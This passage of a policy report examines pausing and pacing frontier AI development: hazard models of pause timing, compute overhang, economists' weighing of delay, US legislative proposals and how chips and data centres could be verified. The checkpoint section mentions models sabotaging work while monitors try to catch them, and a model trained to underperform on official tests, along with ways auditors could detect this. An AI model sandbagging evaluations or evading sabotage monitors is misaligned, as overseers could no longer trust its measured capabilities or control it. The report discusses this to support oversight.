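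That gain is small compared with the risk of mistiming the pause. In the scenario, capability rises slowly for a year and then rapidly, so three-quarters of the hazard from full-speed development falls in the last three months. If safety research stays at its usual level and everything else matches the basic scenario, a pause that begins after about month 16 increases the risk, because by then a dangerous model is already in use and little hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent. Developers who wait for unmistakable evidence could easily pause too late.

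Gan also calculates how much time would be enough for a government that wants to keep the hazard below about 0.05 a month and delay development by no more than a year, the time a rival might need to catch up with a leader that had halted. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times that limit, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. Even with all compute spent on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17 months. Researchers would have 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay.

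The plan fails if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, because 17 months of research would then take more than 30. He can construct a schedule that works if productivity is above 69 per cent of his figure, but he leaves open whether the plan can work between 57 and 69 per cent. Critics of a fixed pause are right that nobody knows how much time is enough, and the calculation shows that the missing number is the productivity of safety research.

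### The chips that pile up

A pause in training can create an overhang if companies keep building data centres and installing chips. They would end the pause with far more compute than they had when it began, and progress would restart faster than before.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on pauses between rival countries, assumes that compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training a new model. It also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, because extra chips bring diminishing returns, so research speed doubles every year. After a two-year pause, compute would have grown 16-fold, and a developer that went back to working as it did before the pause would at first advance four times as fast.

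Some of the time gained by pausing then disappears. If a pause of *n* years comes at the start of the 18-month period and full-speed research follows, Gan's equations give

final delay in years = log₂[1 + (2^*n* − 1) / 2^1.5]

where 2^1.5 is the growth in research capacity over 18 months at full speed. A one-year pause delays the end of the period by only about five months. A two-year pause delays it by about 12 and a half, and the climb that was going to take 18 months takes six and a half.

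In this model, such a fast climb is no more dangerous than a slower one, because step hazard depends on the distance climbed and a faster climb leaves each dangerous model less time at the frontier. Gan finds that a year's pause at the start, followed by an uncontrolled restart, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing in the meantime.

This result assumes that doubling the pace exactly doubles the step hazard per month. If hazard rises faster, as Gan acknowledges it might, the catch-up could cancel the benefit. Anthropic's freeze in April is a reason to think so, since its staff could not check new training tasks fast enough. Checking is partly human work, so running four times as many experiments does not make it four times as fast. The AI Futures Project also fears that AI would advance very quickly once an international agreement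 ended and developers could use the chips that the agreement had kept idle.

The usual reply is that developers don't have to restart at full speed. After a year's pause, with four times the compute, a developer can follow its original path by giving capability research an eighth of its compute instead of half. After a two-year pause, the share falls to about 3 per cent. In this scenario, which Gan calls a replay, every milestone arrives late by the full length of the pause, and the rest of the compute is available for safety research or customers.

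A replay would be hard to enforce because an inspector would have to know how a company divides its compute, and safety research can look much like capability research. The difficulty also grows with the length of the pause. When a company may use only 3 per cent of its compute for capability research, relabelling another 3 per cent doubles that compute and lets the company advance about 1.4 times as fast.

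Governments could instead stop the chips from piling up by changing what the factories make, as in the plan for a ten-year "hardwired" pause. The overhang might also be smaller than Gan's assumption of fixed compute growth implies, because investors who expect a long pause may see less reason to pay for data centres.

### What people would go without

Safety research uses chips that could be serving customers, and a later restart delays the better models they would get. Gan puts a value on both losses. In his most cautious plan, a developer spends a year on nothing but safety, then follows its original development path, with all spare compute going to safety. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 2 per cent. But customers get nothing for two and a half years.

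Measured over five years, that plan costs only 13 per cent of the value of AI services, because most of the value comes at the end, when models are much better and compute is far more plentiful. A cheaper version, with seven and a half months of safety work and a replay that also serves customers, costs about 4 per cent over five years and leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. But even the cheaper version costs about half the value over the first two years, and a government facing an election in that time would have to defend that loss.

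These figures cover what customers get from AI services, but not the deaths that AI might prevent. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, some people would die because of a slowdown. To his credit, he acknowledges this and still proposes one.

### How economists weigh the delay

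Three recent works try to balance such benefits against the risk, and they reach very different answers.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, treats the problem as a bargain between growth and survival in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. Society may switch it off at any time and keep the wealth it has gained. It should do so when a year of life becomes worth more than ten years' growth can justify, or more exactly when

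value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ risk rate = 10

Jones starts this ratio at 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra income less. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the ratio takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people would be 55 times richer if they survived, but they would have accepted a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, which many economists find more realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4 per cent.

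Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks when AI also makes them live longer, even if they care little about more income. Extra years of healthy life do not lose their value the way extra goods do, such as a second car.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), reach a more cautious conclusion because they assume that some harm is irreversible. In their model, different industries can adopt a new technology that raises productivity but may be open to disastrous misuse. Society learns over time whether it is, but industries that have already adopted the technology may be unable to stop using it.

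Whether an industry should wait before adopting a technology can depend on whether it could drop the technology later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that adopting this year rather than next is worth 10 to the industry. There is a 10 per cent chance that the technology is harmful and does damage of 6 every year, and waiting a year would reveal this. If the industry can drop the technology after one bad year, the expected damage is 0.6, so it should adopt now. If it can never drop the technology, the damage adds up to 150 at a discount rate of 4 per cent. The expected damage is then 15, so the industry should wait.

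Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual and then speed up as confidence grows. Counterintuitively, they also find that faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. In the example, damage that grows by 1 per cent a year adds up to 200 rather than 150, while the benefit of adopting this year is still 10. As in the problem Collingridge described, the harm is large because people have built their lives around its source. But the model is about adopting AI across the economy, so it supports slower deployment more directly than it supports a halt in training.

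The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of uncontrolled AI, comes closest to arguing for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people alive now. For them, he argues, building superintelligence is like risky surgery for a fatal condition, because without it they will all die anyway. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by curing ageing. Building it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills them is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

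That figure shows that a person might prefer a terrible gamble to never having superintelligence, but not that the person should gamble today rather than next year, when the odds may be better. Once Bostrom includes progress in safety, he often favours moving quickly to a very capable system and then pausing briefly before using it fully. His reason, which resembles Amodei's, is that safety work is more productive when the system is there to study. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and lists overhang among the dangers.

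The conclusion here depends heavily on excluding future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. On that view, he wrote, lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Jones, Bostrom, and Acemoglu and Lensman disagree partly about values. Jones's answer depends on how much more income is worth to people who are already rich, and Bostrom's depends on whether people who do not exist yet should count. They also make different assumptions about what waiting achieves. In Jones's simple example, the danger per year never falls, so nobody learns anything by waiting. For Acemoglu and Lensman, people learn over time whether the technology is harmful. For Bostrom, the technology can become safer over time, but people die while they wait.

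A rough calculation suggests that this last assumption matters most. The case for delay is weakest if only people alive today count and safe superintelligence would prevent every death. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so under those assumptions another year's wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than about 0.75 per cent of its current value. Since the chance of survival is e^(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard, the year has to reduce *H* by more than about 0.0075.

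With Gan's figures, the first year of delay removes 0.89 from the hazard, more than 100 times the reduction needed to justify that year. The fifth year still removes 0.015, but the sixth removes only 0.005 and would lose more lives than it saves. Four years of delay are worthwhile with a 25 per cent baseline, and three with a 10 per cent baseline. These calculations assume a controlled restart and ignore hazard during the wait. If a year of safety research cuts the hazard by 2 per cent rather than 64, the first year removes only 0.006 with a 25 per cent baseline, and even a one-year delay is a mistake.

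The case for extra time therefore depends heavily on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that on the scale used in the models. The closest evidence comes from experiments such as Chen and colleagues', in which agents closed part of the gap on benchmarks for known failures in small models. Nobody yet knows how to convert a better benchmark score into a lower chance of catastrophe.

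## Domestic rules that could set the pace

A company that cannot tell whether its rivals will slow down has good reason to race. Within one country, a law could remove much of that doubt, because every developer would know that the same regulator could stop the others.

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed common limits. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the five principles that Anthropic's Amodei put forward for American legislation. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test and audit the models. Embedded evaluators would check how safety measures work in practice. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve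 the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards don't match its capabilities.

A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which would rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. They reason that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

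Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI relies on an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei relies on law. OpenAI does not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. This is a serious gap because companies would still have to guess whether their rivals were complying. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing antitrust exemptions only partially protect such agreements, so even a private deal might need help from Congress.

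### How a checkpoint would work

Both plans depend on checkpoints. For example, a law could forbid a company from continuing to train or use a model with a 40-hour time horizon on AI research until the company shows that its monitors catch 99 per cent of sabotage attempts. Nobody has proposed this exact rule, but it is specific enough to show where checkpoints can fail.

Someone has to choose the 40-hour figure and change it if it turns out to be wrong. A bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This would protect developers from a regulator who keeps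 widening the rule, but it could also leave an outdated threshold in force for years.

Compute thresholds go out of date especially fast. Anthropic's framework from June would start at 10²⁵ FLOP and cover only companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. But The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wants yearly reviews and an eventual move to capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They would have the law cover large developers rather than particular models, but a checkpoint would still need a capability level at which a model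 has to stop.

Measurement is also difficult. In the spring of 2026, nobody could have reliably measured a 40-hour horizon, because METR's tests stopped working at about 16 hours. A company might also train its model to do badly on the official tests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors could detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability. It also suggests having AI systems review the company's research for signs that the model was trained to underperform.

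Showing that monitors meet the 99 per cent standard takes a lot of testing. Suppose evaluators plant *n* sabotage attempts and the monitors catch them all. Monitors with a true catch rate of exactly 99 per cent would do this with probability 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches 299. The evaluators therefore need about 300 attempts without a miss to be reasonably confident that the monitors catch more than 99 per cent. Even then, the result holds only for sabotage like the kind they planted, and a more capable model may try something they never thought of.

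Written evidence is easier for companies to supply, but also easier for them to manipulate. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily manipulate. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and another "for real".

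Members of Congress disagree about who should judge the evidence. In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would have the Commerce Department license private verification organisations. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one to judge whether the developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the developer uses a model internally. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, contrasts this with the approach of Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants the government itself to review the most advanced models.

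An assessor that depends on developers for its income has a reason to please them, although the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest. Government reviewers would avoid that problem but might lack the expertise. The government's main body for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, writes that officials fired CAISI's new director, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him. He adds that the rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Mythos Preview.

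Any judge also needs access that the company cannot take away. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, so the company could narrow METR's access just when a finding would delay training. One of the readers noted that bank examiners don't face this problem because the law gives them a right to enter and inspect.

Finally, the law must say what the regulator can block. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require testing before release, but it would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. A rule that covers only release also leaves a company free to use a dangerous model to build its successor. Amodei's principles are much stronger because they would also let the authorities stop training and internal use.

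### Text prediction as a yardstick

OpenAI wants to base its thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*)

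A lower score means better prediction. Raising e to the power of minus the score gives the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token. The table applies this to figures from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI has seen |
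|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | New capabilities expected, of an unknown kind |

Small improvements in prediction have come with very large changes in what models can do. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee, speaking for himself, considers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, a better guide than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on chips would not cover those gains.

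But perplexity would make a poor legal threshold by itself, because it measures only pretraining and misses everything a model learns afterwards. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite being nearly three years apart. A checkpoint based on perplexity alone would have missed the progress made in that time, when METR's estimate of the best time horizon rose more than 50-fold.

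Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with logarithms that add up to −200. If one company's software divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's divides it into 200 longer ones, the first model scores 0.80 and the second scores 1.00. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but companies also train on different data and test on different texts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also complained that the scores are hard to compare.

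In a list of weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki adds that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, each small improvement in the score will bring a larger increase in intelligence. A regulator would have to set the thresholds closer and closer together without knowing where the minimum is.

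Perplexity is more promising as an early warning, because a company can measure it before anyone has taught the model to use its abilities. A sudden drop would be a good reason to test the model more thoroughly. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models, but Pachocki hasn't proposed a number or a date for it.

### Compute shares, waiting periods and risk caps

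The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals in about a week, shortly after the employees' statement of July 2026, and calls them tentative. Even so, they are the most detailed comparison of ways to slow American developers. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies would have to spend all their compute on serving customers, so nobody could train a frontier model. Companies could still stockpile data for later training and make models cheaper to run.

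A milder rule would reserve at least 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with some exceptions, so that auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety research. A company that used the safety share to make its models more capable would then be helping its competitors do the same.

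On the assumptions of Gan's model, such a rule would work well at first but then lose its effect. The AI Futures Project thinks that published safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5 per cent of compute, so the effective share for capability research is 10 per cent. If the share was 50 per cent before, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, speed falls to √(10/50), or about 45 per cent, of its previous level. But if companies' total compute doubles every six months, after about 14 months a 10 per cent share will provide as much compute as the 50 per cent share did originally. A regulator would have to keep tightening the shares, and the AI Futures Project proposes adjusting them in response to measured capabilities.

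A waiting period depends less on how many chips a company owns. If time horizons double every four months, a model that finished training 60 to 90 days ago has about 60 to 70 per cent of the newest model's horizon, so capability researchers would lose fairly little under Amodei's rule. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months instead, which would leave researchers using models with about a fifth of the newest one's horizon. The public would also probably get each model before its developer could use it for AI research.

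Enforcement might be awkward. Developers often keep training a model after they first use it, so they could argue about when the clock starts. Auditors would also need to see what people use the models for and decide whether each use counts as AI research.

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would limit risk directly. Several outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming month, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit such as 1 per cent. Unlike a rule on compute shares, this would let a company move faster by becoming safer, for example by choosing a less efficient design that is easier to monitor.

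However, a monthly cap does not determine the total risk. If three companies each run a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42 per cent, close to the 40 per cent that the AI Futures Project thinks achievable. If the cap slows the companies so that the same advances take 30 months, the total rises to 60 per cent. To keep the total at 40 per cent, the regulator would have to set the monthly limit at about 0.6 per cent, or cap each company's total risk for the whole period.

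| Instrument | Proposed figure | What an auditor must establish | When it slows development most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | How a company uses its chips | Early, while models are weaker |
| Capability checkpoint | None yet | How capable the model is and whether its safeguards work | At each threshold |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days, or nine months | When training ended and what counts as AI research | Late, when models do most of the research |
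| Cap on assessed risk | About 1% a month per company | The chance of catastrophe | When the estimated risk is highest |
| Prohibition | No superintelligence | Whether a system fits the legal definition | As models approach the definition |

Amodei argued in September that companies could get around limits on compute more easily than assessments of a model's behaviour, according to NDTV Profit. He may be right about training compute, since better methods get more from each chip. But an auditor can count chips, whereas nobody can directly observe a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The AI Futures Project accepts this and recommends starting with the simpler rules while assessors learn to estimate such risks.

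### Prohibiting superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that goes much further than any of these rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Some current employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

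The bill's definition of superintelligence is a weakness. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that existing frontier models already qualify, since they write software and solve research problems in mathematics. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has a narrower definition, which requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its general intelligence.

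The difference matters because the penalties are severe. A person who tries to evade the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. A company could face what the bill calls the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and loss of its charter. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence someone had built.

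The pause might also be long, and the bill sets no deadline. Congress would have to fund the department, which would then have to hire experts and write its rules. American agencies often need one to two years just to consult the public and publish a final rule. Advanced development would stop during all of this, which supporters may welcome.

A ban is easy to explain and does not require an official to certify that a dangerous system is safe. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects "ban superintelligence" to become the main slogan after a serious AI accident. Lawmakers would already need a careful definition at that point, because they might have only days to write one.

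### What the government can do now

No federal statute governs how companies build, test or release frontier models, as Trahan said in June (quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*). The executive order signed that month created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. States have passed their own laws, but these mainly require transparency.

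In practice, the federal government has already blocked models. Within weeks of the order, Ball wrote, the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable and had OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. He calls this a licensing system whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports Representative Ted Lieu's complaint that the Commerce Department had awkwardly relied on an export law to hold back Anthropic's models for a time. Lieu's bill would create formal procedures for responding to incidents, from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown.

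The AI Futures Project believes that the government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. One reader replied that no statute mentions limits on training or on the use of compute. The president might try the emergency-powers law that he used for tariffs, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it does not authorise tariffs. He might also try the Defense Production Act, though Congress wrote it to make factories produce more. Another reader answered that the events of June had shown what an administration can do without clear authority. Both readers have a point, but companies would be far more likely to challenge a long slowdown in court than a delay of a few weeks.

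The White House Accord on Super Intelligence added no legal powers, though President Trump called it "morally binding". He signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Altman has suggested that the companies could use the accord to discuss perplexity as a shared standard. Amodei also welcomed it, but argues that the public is at risk if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments, according to *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026). InfoCom also reports that Trump opposes strict rules partly because he thinks they would let China catch up.

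### Congress and public opinion

The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026 by a wide margin. Wiblin gives them at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. An AI bill would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

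Wiblin doubts that rules strong enough to slow the race could get so many votes soon. He thinks measures against the theft of model parameters, and perhaps protection for whistleblowers, might. Congress could put money for CAISI into the annual defence bill, which a president finds hard to veto. Congress could also make company staff testify under oath about what they are training.

Congress also has to decide how far a federal law should override state laws. OpenAI's June blueprint would copy the main state laws into federal law and stop states from adding to them, as described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they have followed the rules.

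Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI likes these principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. In a public post reproduced by Common Dreams, he wrote that the company had supported only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, this was an industry draft that would have let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent. He suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

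Most Americans say they want caution. Wiblin reports that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. He writes that four in five, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, would keep safety rules even if they slowed development. That second finding matches *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey of about 3,100 adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security at the cost of speed, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The first option combined two popular aims, and neither option mentioned jobs, medicine or China.

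Polls find less support for stopping AI development. In the Future of Life Institute's poll of about 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Rethink Priorities' *US Public Opinion of AI Policy and Risk* (2023) found that 51 per cent of about 2,400 adults supported a pause in AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. Polling by YouGov that spring had found 58 to 61 per cent support, and Rethink Priorities thought its own more neutral wording might explain the difference.

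Wording can therefore move support for a pause by perhaps ten points, which matters when the lower figure is barely half. The 2023 polls also predate any serious incident, so support may have grown. These surveys are good evidence that voters would tolerate safety rules, but weaker evidence that they would accept the drawbacks of a long halt. Wiblin ranks AI as only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash in the midterms, so a politician who ignores the majority may not lose much support.

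### Incumbents and the officials with the off switch

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, attacked Amodei's essay on two grounds, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thinks regulating companies that can afford large legal teams will let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off.

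Incumbents can still benefit, because large companies can spread the cost of an audit over more revenue and lobby over the details, as OpenAI has done on the FRONTIER Act. Amuse on X worries about a shortage of assessors. If only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, a new company could run out of money while it waits.

Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed assessor. The bill counts affiliates, so a large company could not avoid the requirement by splitting itself up. Government auditors would check every year whether there are enough assessors. Pacing rules also restrain the leading companies most. A company a year behind loses little if it has to wait 90 days before using a frontier model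 it does not yet have, and it gains time to catch up.

A greater worry is that the rules will be too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, also quoted by Common Dreams, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. Companies might then carry on much as before, but with official approval. Simple limits on compute would be harder to weaken quietly, since the regulator would not have to certify that anything is safe.

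Officials also pose a danger. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to take control of frontier AI as they did of earlier military technologies, and fears that this control will end up with intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm that badly designed regulation could do. They would reject any new regulatory body that someone could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

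The AI Futures Project concedes that its preferred rule, the cap on assessed risk, is the easiest to abuse. An assessor could exaggerate the danger from a company that the president dislikes, and nobody could prove that the judgement was biased. A compute rule applies equally to every frontier company, and a breach is easier to prove. The rules that best track danger also depend most on judgement, so a government that cannot be trusted with discretion may have to accept cruder limits.

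Officials can exercise these powers even if the law leaves them out, as the treatment of Fable showed. A statute could at least require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal. Amodei wants the authorities to follow clear procedures when they block a model. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent and give companies an administrative review, but would limit courts' review of provisional orders. Congress could make those orders expire after a few weeks unless a judge renewed them, which would still leave enough time to deal with an emergency.

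## Checking compliance through chips, data centres and research

Any rule that slows or stops training depends on someone noticing when a developer breaks it. Most verification proposals start with compute because advanced chips are expensive physical objects that very few companies can make, whereas algorithms and data are information that people can copy and hide.

According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. It prints them with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells. Three Berkeley professors write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that each machine ships in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that a $400 million purchase is much easier to trace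 than a $40,000 one.

Large data centres are hard to hide too. Satellites can photograph them, and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw roughly 140 megawatts with their cooling, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. But 16 H100s need only about 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. Tracking compute therefore works much better for monitoring big projects than small ones, and its usefulness depends heavily on how small a dangerous project can become.

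### From the factory to the training run

Inspectors at a chip factory, such as one run by TSMC, could count the AI chips made there and record who ordered them. This would show how much new computing power the factory produces, but it would not account for chips that left before inspections began. *The Closing Window* (2026), which analyses how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says new production is much easier to track than chips already sold. Even new chips can reach the wrong buyer. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that TSMC has made over three million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of American rules.

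The sale also leaves records. Fithian, the Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus that a business buying $10 million worth of computers will certainly report the purchase to the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose large deductions. These records don't cover rentals, in which the chip stays where it is and only its user changes. When the United States stopped Chinese companies from ordering the best Nvidia chips through foreign affiliates, many rented computing power in Southeast Asia instead, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

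The US government moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Within ten days, Nvidia had reportedly suspended some sales in four countries. Export controls can evidently take effect quickly when one company sells most of the chips.

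Once the chip is in Texas, inspectors could match its serial number to the factory's records and compare the site's electricity use with its declared equipment. They would notice missing chips but would not learn what the remaining ones are computing. This is a serious limitation because a site with 100,000 H100s can complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in under three hours. That assumes each chip trains in low-precision arithmetic at half its peak speed, which is about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

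Auditors therefore have to check the computation itself. Lui (2026) mentions two techniques in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*. In sampled recomputation, auditors repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared job on hardware they trust and compare the results. A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing the model or the data. Both techniques can expose a false record, but they can't find a job that the company never recorded.

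To catch unrecorded jobs, auditors need to account for every chip's time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on making its models more capable and 19 per cent on customers, and leaves 7 per cent idle. If that company had 100,000 H100s, the chips reported as idle could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 40 hours, so an auditor would need to check even that 7 per cent.

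Export licences, tax records, satellite images and companies' own computer logs already exist, but there is no worldwide chip register, no verified compute accounts and no reliable way to prove what a large data centre has computed. Fithian concedes that the tools for checking how people use chips are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable.

### A draft agreement with numbers

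The most complete plan for using such checks is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. The draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until the safety problems are solved, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and would at first be the only members of its executive council. A technical body would coordinate verification.

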